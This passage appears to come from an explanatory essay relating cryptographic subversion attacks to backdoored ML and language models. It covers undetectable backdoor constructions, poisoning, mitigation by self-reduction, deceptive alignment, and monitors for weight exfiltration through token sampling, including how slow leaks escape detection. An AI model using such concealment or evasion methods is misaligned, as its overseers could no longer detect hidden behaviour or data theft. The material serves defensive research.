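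Alice could also refuse the update and keep using the old program. If she can store a whole program as safely as samples, this is simpler, and she doesn't have to worry about running out of samples. Samples are more useful when she can't keep the honest version, for example because it is a device she has to send to Bob, or because the old program has a flaw that the update fixes.

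## How far a backdoored model resembles a subverted program

Alice can refuse an update because she already has a program that works. An organisation that buys an AI model often has no working alternative, because it can't train a model itself. The supplier delivers a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step, usually by a method called gradient descent, to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and it is very hard to tell from them what the network will do.

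Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine that the IRS, the US tax authority, hires a company called Eve to train a model that screens tax returns. A human auditor examines the returns it flags as possible fraud, and the IRS approves the rest without review. The model is right on 90% of randomly chosen returns, but Eve has hidden a backdoor in it. The model might pass every return from a secret list of favoured people and flag everyone on a second list. Or it might approve a fraudulent return after a tiny change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve has the key needed to find such changes, so it can sell them to tax evaders.

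### What testers provably cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a customer could ever find such a backdoor. In their definition, a dishonest supplier runs a training procedure that returns a model and a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change any input slightly so that a yes-or-no model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no tester with a feasible amount of computing time can distinguish the supplier's models from those of an honest training procedure. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, while a white-box tester also has the full description of the model, including every weight.

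If one-way functions exist, as almost all of cryptography assumes, then every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no black-box tester can detect. The proof uses the signature design that Bellare, Riepel and Shea later adapted to public algorithms. Any input that carries a valid signature triggers the backdoor, and only the supplier can produce such a signature.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) states that a white-box tester would easily discover it.

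The white-box theorems cover only two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, where the first layer is a fixed set of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The dishonest supplier draws those random numbers from a distribution that hides a secret direction but looks like the usual bell curve. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. The supplier runs the customer's algorithm on the customer's data and cheats only in generating the random numbers.

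The other theorem covers neural networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It depends on the planted clique conjecture, that nobody can efficiently detect a fairly small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Eggen and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weaker than usual in cryptography. A tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

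The Fourier backdoor also has a practical weakness, because the supplier triggers it by adding the same secret change to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, so Eve's first client could resell the service.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that customers can't, in general, remove a backdoor by training the model further on their own data. Any network can be turned into one that gives the same answers, is larger by only a constant factor, and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can't change the vote, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the weights as they were.

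A customer would probably notice a model that never learns anything. The signature backdoor is more worrying because most natural versions of it also survive further training, while the rest of the model can learn normally. The signature check never succeeds on ordinary data, so training generally leaves it unchanged. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training was left open.

### Larger networks and language models

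Commercial models have many trained layers, so the 2022 white-box theorems don't apply to them directly. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any network that its supplier obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, and an honest company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. Assuming a strong form of obfuscation, the paper proves that a supplier can plant a backdoor that white-box testers can't detect and outsiders can't copy.

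The result extends to language models, given a suitable method for hiding a signal in ordinary text. The work is purely theoretical, and known methods for the kind of obfuscation it requires are far too inefficient to use in practice. The theorem compares the backdoored model with an honest model that is also obfuscated, so it does not apply when a customer refuses obfuscated models.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a supplier can backdoor a deep network without obfuscation. For any input, the key lets the supplier find a different one that the network treats as almost identical. The first layer must be random, frozen and smaller than the input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

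The bound on a tester's advantage holds even with unlimited computing time, but it isn't negligible. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the bound is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives 0.1, which is far above the bounds for the attacks on encryption.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers closer to those in use, including Vision Transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three published detectors did little better than chance on average. The backdoor reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on clean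 data, weakened the backdoor only in some cases. Choudhary and colleagues also offer a proof of undetectability, while Eggen and colleagues, who attacked similar networks, only conjecture it.

Planting such a backdoor may not take much expertise. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the core of the 2022 construction with two free Python libraries. They found no statistical evidence that the backdoored models' weights or behaviour differed from those of clean models. The failure of a few tests to detect the backdoor is weak evidence that every test would fail, so the argument for undetectability still depends on the lattice assumption, which they did not examine.

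Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues for writing cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Without the key, nobody can feasibly trigger the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. But someone inspecting the weights may still be able to tell that something is there, so this is not white-box undetectability. Apart from the result on obfuscated models, no theorem cited here establishes that a language model's weights can completely conceal a backdoor.

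### What carries over from encryption

The definitions in the two fields have the same structure. A tester tries to tell a dishonest product from an honest one, and may know everything about the attack except the secret key. Most of the proofs show that a successful tester could also solve a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite Young and Yung's work on cryptographic backdoors as a forerunner.

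The backdoor key does the same job as a subversion key. In the signature construction, the model doesn't contain this key, just as Young and Yung's sealed devices don't contain theirs.

A backdoored model can respond to secret triggers, as a subverted program can, and triggers are easier to deliver to a model. A subverter may struggle to get Alice to encrypt a trigger, but anyone can file a tax return for the model to read. The model's supplier can also turn almost any return into a trigger with a small change, so a client doesn't have to submit anything strange.

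As before, random testing fails because it is unlikely to include a trigger. Suppose Eve's list of favoured people contains 1,000 of 150 million taxpayers. A test on 10,000 random returns has about a 6% chance of including one from anyone on the list. If the trigger is a valid signature, the chance of including one at random is negligible.

### What a model changes for the defender

The defender's biggest problem is probably that the tax model has no specification for a watchdog to compare it with. The IRS trains a model because it can't write down exactly which returns are fraudulent. An honest model with 90% accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 tests, and a mistake that Eve planted looks like any other. But with deterministic encryption, a single wrong ciphertext proves that the program has departed from its specification.

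The IRS does have correct answers for some inputs, such as past returns that auditors have examined. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues stress that the supplier doesn't control these answers and that accuracy is easy to measure. About 10,000 examples are enough to estimate it to within roughly one percentage point. An accuracy figure can't reliably show whether the model is right about any particular return, but under further assumptions it can be enough to remove a backdoor without finding it.

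Without a specification, it is also unclear what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from. The 2022 white-box theorems avoid this problem because the honest weights are random numbers from a known distribution. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a fully trained network. Choudhary and colleagues therefore created their own standard of comparison by adding random noise to a clean model's weights. They prove that the noise doesn't change any answer in which the original model is confident enough. They also prove that telling the backdoored model from the noisy one is infeasible under a standard assumption.

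Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a sound detector has to accept any model that gives the same answers as a clean one. That is a good argument about detectors that must never reject a harmless model, but a cautious customer doesn't have to meet that standard. If honest suppliers don't add such noise and the customer can recognise it, the customer can reject every noisy model and lose very little.

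Honest training also has no single correct result. Two runs with different random starting weights produce different models, which may be equally accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as a malicious choice among all the models that are accurate enough. The "danger of choice" that Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway described in encryption therefore hurts the defender here too. The designers of an encryption scheme can remove the choice by allowing only one acceptable ciphertext, but a customer can't easily do the same for models.

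The customer could try to remove the choice by specifying the data and the training algorithm and asking for proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers, because their white-box backdoors change only those numbers. The customer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also doesn't solve the problem for a customer like the IRS, which is paying Eve to decide how to train the model.

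The difference in harm mostly helps the defender. An encryption program that leaks its key once may expose years of messages, while Eve's backdoor gets only one wrong decision per return submitted. A defence can therefore tolerate an occasional failure that would be disastrous in encryption. The IRS could also audit a random 1% of approved returns. If 500 evaders used Eve's service, the audit would have a 99% chance of catching at least one, though the approval might look like an ordinary mistake by the model. However, a reverse firewall can't correct a wrong answer.

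Small, carefully chosen changes to an input often make even a clean network give the wrong answer, and attackers can look for such changes without a key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues reply that their backdoors need much smaller changes and work even in models that honest training would have made robust. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that, for the Fourier backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the supplier. The 2022 theorem therefore proves that the supplier can hide a backdoor, but not that the backdoor gives the supplier a power others lack. In the networks Bogdanov and colleagues study, however, the key provably gives the supplier a large advantage.

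Finally, the defender often has the model's weights. The definitions of ASAs assume a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads a model can examine every weight and observe the model's internal activity on any input. This access helps with detecting backdoors. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that output tests missed a trained backdoor in language models when the tester didn't know the trigger, while probes of internal activity caught some of the altered models.

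How much the weights help a defender depends on how the supplier installed the backdoor. The most common method in research on language models is poisoning, which adds training examples that pair triggers with the response the attacker wants. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor can't have cryptographic strength if the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the examples. Training that installs the rule is a way of learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the process. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it.

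Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule would have meant solving a hard lattice problem. In practice, the defender may lack examples to learn from, because someone who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has no known triggers.

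The theorem also doesn't cover a supplier who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as Eve could. Against such a supplier, full access to the weights may not be enough. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models a defender who must decide whether a given input is a trigger, and proves that this is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Customers who use a model only through an online service are in an even weaker position, because they don't have the weights and the black-box theorem applies to every kind of model.

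## Removing a backdoor from a model without finding it

Even if the IRS can never tell whether Eve's model has a backdoor, it may be able to make the model safe to use, which is called backdoor mitigation. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to handwashing, an analogy they borrow from the cryptographer Or Zamir. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise. The researchers build on ideas from the 1980s, when computer scientists worked out how to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some unknown inputs.

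### Asking about random inputs

Suppose a program is meant to compute an additive function f, meaning that f(x + u) = f(x) + f(u) for all x and u. For example, f might multiply by 7 modulo 101. A saboteur has changed the program's answers on five of the 101 inputs, or about 5%, and one of those is 20. A user who wants f(20) can draw a random number u, ask for f(20 + u) and f(u), and subtract. If u is 64, the user asks about 84 and 64 instead of 20. The program returns 83 and 44, and the difference is 39, which is the correct answer.

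Because u is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, the program has a 5% chance of being wrong about u, and the same chance of being wrong about 20 + u. The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is therefore at most 10%. The user can run the process nine times with fresh values of u and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least five of the nine attempts are wrong. The chance of that is at most about 0.09%, and with 25 attempts it falls to at most about one in 6 million.

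This method is called random self-reduction, and it protects even the inputs the saboteur cares about most. Russell and colleagues' masks for encryption use the same idea. Here too, the user has to trust a few simple operations, in this case an addition, a subtraction and a vote. The program must also have no memory, or it could subtract 64 from 84 and recover the user's real input.

### Why nearby inputs are not enough

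Each query must look random on its own. If the user drew only small values of u, x + u would always be close to x, and the saboteur could corrupt the program's answers on every input near x. With a million possible inputs, a program could be wrong on every input within 1,000 of its target and still be right on 99.8% of them.

Randomized smoothing, a popular defence against inputs designed to fool a model, has this weakness. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds a little random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, give the guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a fraction p of noisy copies get the winning answer, no change to the input smaller than

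R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

Smoothing can stop Eve from selling tax evaders tiny changes to their returns if the backdoor doesn't affect most similar returns, because the model's outputs on the noisy copies then outvote its output on the altered return. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* notes that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 for models that meet a smoothness condition.

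Adding noise doesn't help against Eve's list of favoured people. Eve can make the model approve a favoured person's return and every return close to it, so the noisy copies all get the dishonest answer. These returns are such a small share of the total that the model's measured accuracy barely changes. More noise might move the copies outside the range Eve corrupted, but it would also make honest and fraudulent returns harder to tell apart, and with enough noise every return would get the same answer.

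### The same result whichever model arrives

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needed to define success without referring to any particular backdoor. They treat a backdoor as a malicious choice among accurate models, so they require a mitigator to make that choice irrelevant, much as unique ciphertexts do for encryption.

In the definition, the defender can query the supplied model and draw random examples with trusted labels. For each possible population of examples, there is a fixed "canonical" distribution of clean models, which doesn't depend on what the supplier delivers. It could be, for instance, the models that an honest training procedure would produce. A mitigator is secure if two conditions hold for every supplied model whose error rate is at most ε₀:

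- The mitigator's output has essentially the canonical distribution.
- The output's error rate is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, "essentially" means that the probability of any event differs by at most a negligible amount between the two distributions. Even a tester with unlimited computing time could then learn almost nothing about which model the supplier delivered.

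The definition doesn't guarantee every taxpayer a correct answer, because a canonical model still makes mistakes, but Eve can't influence who benefits from them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their reasoning to the case for differential privacy, which reassures people that sharing their data will hardly change a published result. If the IRS would trust a canonical model, it has no reason to distrust one that is practically the same.

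A defender could satisfy the definition by discarding the supplied model and training a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than training. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local mitigator produces a clean answer for one input, which can take much less work.

### Rebuilding the whole model

Suppose each tax return consists of 50 yes-or-no fields, with yes written as 1 and no as −1. Any rule for flagging returns can be written as a weighted sum of products of fields. For example, if the correct rule is to flag a return when at least two of the fields A, B and C are "yes", and 1 means "flag", the rule is

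½A + ½B + ½C − ½ABC.

The weights are called Fourier coefficients. Only four of the 2^50 possible products have a nonzero weight in this rule. A function is τ-heavy if each of its nonzero weights has an absolute value of at least τ, so this rule is ½-heavy.

The global mitigator works on rules that are close to a heavy function. It applies the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a tool from cryptography, to Eve's model. The algorithm queries the model on well-chosen inputs and finds all the products with large weights without trying all 2^50 products. The mitigator keeps this list, discards the model, and then estimates the weights from returns with trusted labels. To estimate the weight of ABC, it multiplies each label by the return's values of A, B and C and averages the results.

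Eve can influence only the list, and every sufficiently accurate model provably gives the same list. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 1 in 576 for this rule. At that accuracy, no weight in Eve's model can differ from the correct one by more than τ/3, or 1/6. The four real weights are therefore still at least 1/3 in size, and all the others are at most 1/6. A cutoff between 1/6 and 1/3 finds the right products, wherever Eve has put the errors.

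No weight in a yes-or-no rule can be larger than 1, so the theorem never allows an error rate above 1 in 144. The supplied model must be at least 99.3% accurate, and the true labels must be just as close to a heavy function. The tax model in Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' example is 90% accurate, so their theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes that every combination of fields is equally likely, which is not true of real tax returns.

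Their best case for global mitigation is a family of rules that includes decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of fields, n. The known method for learning such rules from random examples takes time that grows roughly as n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists. Mitigation takes polynomial time. However, the weights in these rules can be as small as 2/n, so with 1,024 fields, mitigation would require a supplied model that is wrong on at most one return in about 38 million. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the IRS would need about 113 million labelled returns on which the model made no mistakes.

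### Correcting one answer at a time

Local mitigation is closer to the additive example. Suppose the model estimates how much tax a person owes from n numbers, and the true amount is nearly a linear function of them. Adding a random u to the person's numbers no longer works, because real quantities have limits and the result might fall outside the range of ordinary returns. The model could give any answer there without losing accuracy.

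Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead use a random line. Let x* be the return in question. The mitigator picks a random return x, draws a line from x* through x to the edge of the permitted region, and picks a second return x′ on that line. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so the mitigator can calculate the answer for x* from the model's answers for x and x′.

The mitigator must choose x′ so that it also looks like a random return. To do this, the mitigator chooses its distance r from x* with a probability proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the number of dimensions. This makes x′ uniformly distributed over the whole region. Choosing x′ evenly along the line would put it near x* too often. If the region is a ten-dimensional ball centred on x*, only 1/1,024 of its volume lies within half the radius, but an evenly chosen point would land there half the time.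 Eve could then spoil half of the queries by corrupting only that small core.

In high dimensions, both points usually end up far from x* and close to each other, so extending the line back to x* magnifies small errors. Suppose the correct values are 26 at distance 0.8 from x* and 28 at distance 0.9. Extending the line through them back to distance 0 gives 10. If the model returns 28.1 instead of 28, the result is 9.2, so an error of 0.1 in the model's output becomes an error of 0.8 in the result.

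The mitigator repeats the process many times, drops pairs of points that are too close together, and takes the median. In the basic version, 12,800 queries keep the chance of failure below one in 100 million, however large n is. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, while fitting a linear function from scratch takes at least about n of them.

The guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n. With n = 100 numbers per return, the IRS can be sure of an answer within $1,000 of the canonical one only if Eve's model is accurate to within 50 cents on at least 99% of returns. The true tax must also follow a linear formula that closely. Even then, Eve can choose where the answer falls within the $1,000 margin.

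A second version removes some of that control. It uses trusted examples to estimate how far Eve's model leans in one direction, then subtracts that bias. If the errors in the true labels are random and symmetric, the average answer for every return is exactly what the true formula gives. Eve can still make the answers more scattered but can't systematically favour anybody. Errors also grow more slowly with n. But with fewer than about 300,000 labelled examples, the proof guarantees nothing, because its bound on the chance of failure is above 1. A customer with that many examples could usually fit a linear formula with a few thousand inputs directly, without Eve's model.

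The same approach works for polynomials, which can include products and powers of the inputs. It is easiest to follow in modular arithmetic, where there are no rounding errors. Alam and Saalmann describe a method that draws a random line through x* and queries the model at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on along it. For a polynomial of degree 2, three correct answers determine the value at x*:

p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

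Each of the three points looks random on its own. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. A majority vote over many lines then makes the final answer very likely to be correct.

With real numbers, small errors grow much faster than in the linear case. For degree d, the proof allows them to grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. With 100 inputs and degree 2, this is about 4 billion, so an answer within $1,000 requires a model accurate to less than a millionth of a dollar. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that roughly this growth is unavoidable in a related problem where the defender must recover the polynomial exactly. Their method still uses far less data than learning the polynomial from scratch, but it only helps when the model is already nearly perfect.

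### When the supplied model is no help

All of these results assume that the defender knows roughly what form the true labels take. Eve can write any model, but she does not control the true labels, such as how much tax each person owes. Checking their form is harder than checking the model's accuracy, though possible in some cases, and if the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

Some such assumption is necessary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman about learners who can query the correct function directly. If a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs, these queries save almost nothing compared with learning from random examples, because a learner can take a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and look up the answer to any query in it. An honest supplier's model is at best the correct function, so a mitigator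 that worked for every distribution would save almost nothing over training.

This argument doesn't apply if the defender knows that inputs are uniformly distributed, because it treats a sample as the whole population, and that sample is far from uniform. Cryptographers believe queries can help enormously in that case. For example, they think learning a parity function (a single product of fields) from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds it easily with queries.

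Even with uniform inputs, the labels must have some structure. If a separate coin toss decided the correct answer for each return, knowing the answer for one would not help predict any other. A mitigator that used k labelled examples and q queries would then do no better than a learner with a small multiple of k + q examples. Random self-reduction works only when the correct answers on other inputs determine the one the user wants.

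### A trigger chosen by chance

In Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' model, nature chooses the data and the attacker chooses the input to corrupt. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu reversed both choices in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
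3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but agree with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random because the defender could not win the game if the attacker chose it. The attacker could start with a function that already had an odd exception at the trigger, remove the exception, and call the result the backdoored version. The defender would have no way to know which of the two functions was the original.

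The defender has no trusted labels but can examine the function's code. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by learning from the suspect function's answers. They collect its answers on a batch of random inputs, use them to predict its answer on the input in question, and repeat with new batches. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, they reject the input. The batches must be small enough that most contain no altered inputs.

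How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs its functions can label in every possible way. The defence almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise no defence can almost always succeed. For example, suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker may alter one input in a million (ε = 0.000001). A batch of 200,000 inputs then has at most about a 20% chance of containing an altered one, and with enough batches, the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

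The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. The reverse isn't always true, because some defences don't involve learning. With uniform inputs, for instance, a defender can protect a decision tree by checking how many tests an input passes through before reaching an endpoint. A random input reaches a particular endpoint after 30 tests with probability 2^−30. If the tree has 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million passes through that many tests, so any input that does is suspicious. A trigger must reach an endpoint this rare in either the original tree or the altered one. Because the trigger is chosen at random, it probably does so in the altered one.

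Eve's list of favoured people fits the model of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, because Eve decides who is on the list but doesn't control the tax returns. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker control the data, but their result doesn't protect against an attacker who can look for a convenient trigger. Their defender also has a harder job than a mitigator, because it must work out the original function's answer on a particular input, while a mitigator must give only an answer that Eve couldn't influence.

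Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when it doesn't. They acknowledge that nobody picks the trigger at random in that case. They are also wary of defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. They have more hope for methods that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but they know of few examples.

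### When many answers are right

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that defending by mitigation and defending by detection are equivalent for classification tasks. When each input has one correct label, a defender with a reliable way to get that label can compare it with the model's answer and flag the input if the two differ.

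Generative tasks, such as writing text, can have many correct answers, so a disagreement no longer shows that the model is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which a defender can mitigate attacks but provably can't detect them, assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist. The mitigation needs far fewer examples than the original training.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a rewritten version of the paper, focuses on when the defender does the work. In one of its artificial tasks, each input has a level, and a valid answer is another input at a higher level. For example, an answer to an input at level 10,000 must be at level 10,100 or above. Reaching a higher level takes a long calculation whose steps a computer can't do in parallel. An attacker can keep feeding the model's answers back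 into it until the next answer would take more computation than the model's training did. The model then gives an invalid answer.

Half of the inputs have an encrypted difficulty level, so the defender can't recognise the difficult ones. But the encryption is homomorphic, so the defender can continue the calculation without decrypting the input. By doing this after receiving the input, the defender can answer correctly with roughly the square root of the computation used for training. No fixed model published in advance can withstand the attack if it is trained within the same budget and limited in size.

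Gluch and colleagues see this as formal evidence that extra computation when answering can make AI systems more robust, as some experiments with reasoning models have found. The evidence is indirect, because their defender does a separate calculation and doesn't use the published model. Their defender also trained the model honestly and is worried only about malicious inputs. The results therefore don't give the IRS a way to clean a model that Eve trained, but they suggest that mitigation could still be possible for generated text even where detection is not.

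### The gap to language models

No one has found a random self-reduction for the general work that language models do. Neekon Vafa, who co-wrote the mitigation paper with Goldwasser and Shafer, gave an MIT lecture in April 2026. Alam and Saalmann's notes on the lecture list as open questions whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way and how well such cleaning could work in practice.

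For a language model, a self-reduction would have to turn a user's request into several others, each of which looked like a random ordinary request, whatever the original was. It would then have to combine the model's replies reliably into an answer to the original request. Rewording the request isn't enough. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw whenever it works on a certain company's software. Every rewording still mentions the software, so all of them trigger the backdoor, just as Eve's corrupted region contains every noisy copy of a tax return. Rewording can disrupt a trigger that depends on an exact string, but a supplier who expects this can use a subject as the trigger instead.

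Users could hide parts of some requests. For example, they could replace the names in a letter with random ones before asking for a summary, then restore the real names in the summary. This would protect against a trigger based on a name if nothing else in the letter identified the person. But a user can't replace the subject of a legal question with a random one and still get a useful answer.

A few tasks that people give language models do have self-reductions. To check a sum, a user can add a random number to one term, subtract it from the other, and ask for the new total. But a calculator uses less computation and is more reliable. For most tasks that require a language model, nobody can write down how the answer to one question follows from the answers to unrelated ones.

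A customer could instead train a new language model on the suspect model's replies to ordinary requests, as Christiano and colleagues' defender does with simpler functions. If the trigger is rare enough, the replies will probably include no examples of the triggered behaviour for the new model to learn. But the customer would have to pay for another round of training, and the proofs cover only functions that the defender can learn reliably from examples. This approach also fails if the supplier has hidden something harmful in the ordinary replies. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that self-reduction could one day help clean real models.

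## Testing a model, recomputing its outputs and relying on trusted references

Nobody knows how to mask a request to a language model, so a customer who can't clean a suspect model has to check it or rely on something more trustworthy. The remaining defences against ASAs suggest ways of doing both. Only a few of the comparisons with encryption below come from the AI researchers, and those are attributed to them by name.

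### Recomputing the output from a fixed seed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random. A subverted server can hide data in each of these picks, through the same "danger of choice" that lets a subverted encryption program hide a key in its IV.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls a company's server and uses this channel to smuggle out the model's weights. They keep the random sampling but have the server derive its random numbers from a recorded seed, so a second, trusted server can repeat each pick.

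Suppose the model gives "reply" a probability of 0.5, "answer" 0.3 and "response" 0.2, and the seed produces the number 0.62. The three probabilities, laid end to end, cover the ranges 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1. Since 0.62 falls in the second range, the server must send "answer". If it sends "reply", the second server will detect the mismatch. Fixing the seed, like using a shared counter in encryption, leaves only one correct output to compare with.

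In practice, the match isn't perfect, because computers round off their results and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. If the seed had produced 0.7999 and the second server had computed the first two probabilities as 0.4999 and 0.2999, its result would have been "response" instead of "answer". Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of tokens are close enough to a boundary between two tokens for rounding to matter. Their checker therefore scores how plausible each token is given the seed and a little numerical noise, and flags implausible ones.

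This limits how much data an attacker can send without being flagged. A position carries no hidden data if the checker would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two. An unchecked server with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could put up to 17 bits in each position.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the method cuts the attacker's information rate to less than 0.5% of the original, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. (The paper's abstract gives this rate as 0.01, which would be 1%.) The theft would take at least 200 times as long, so an intruder who could otherwise take a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

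These figures were measured on ordinary prompts, and an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties. But the calculation assumes the attacker can freely choose any token the checker would accept, so a real attack would probably achieve less.

The company also has to trust that the second server is honest, that the logs are complete, and that the intruder can't leak data through timing. The intruder must not be able to choose the seed either, because the seed would then become the hidden channel. Rinberg and colleagues compare this danger with the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in the random numbers used for training.

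Checking a response takes less computation than generating it, because the second server can process the finished text in a single pass. The server can also check just a random sample, as long as the intruder can't predict which responses it will pick. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A cryptographic proof that the first server ran the model correctly would remove the need for a trusted second server, but Rinberg and colleagues put the time required at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation.

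### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder might leave too little evidence in any one response to stand out from rounding errors. Rinberg and colleagues left it to each company to decide how to combine evidence across responses. This is difficult because a company that keeps checking indefinitely will eventually see unusual outputs even from an honest server.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) solved this with a running score that works like a gambler's winnings. The score starts at 1, and the monitor bets that each response will contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. Suppose 5% of honest responses contain one. At the highest stake the method allows, such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5, and its absence halves the score. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5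 = 1, so the score isn't expected to grow.

By a theorem from 1939, an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest mismatch rates, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The real monitor runs seven such bets at once, each for a different size of mismatch, and averages their scores.

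They tested the monitor on four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, it caught the leak in all 1,000 simulated streams of responses for every model, usually within 6 to 14 responses. It raised no alarms on honest streams. They also tried raising the alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classifier would label dangerous. This simpler rule, which Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed, missed these attacks and raised false alarms on nearly every honest stream.

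An attacker who knew the seed and leaked slowly was much harder to catch. At about 0.03 bits per token, the monitor did not detect the leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 responses. Stealing a whole model at that rate would take a huge amount of text, but a 128-bit key like Alice's would fit in about 4,200 tokens, or 15 responses of the average length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can slow the theft of weights but does not protect small secrets.

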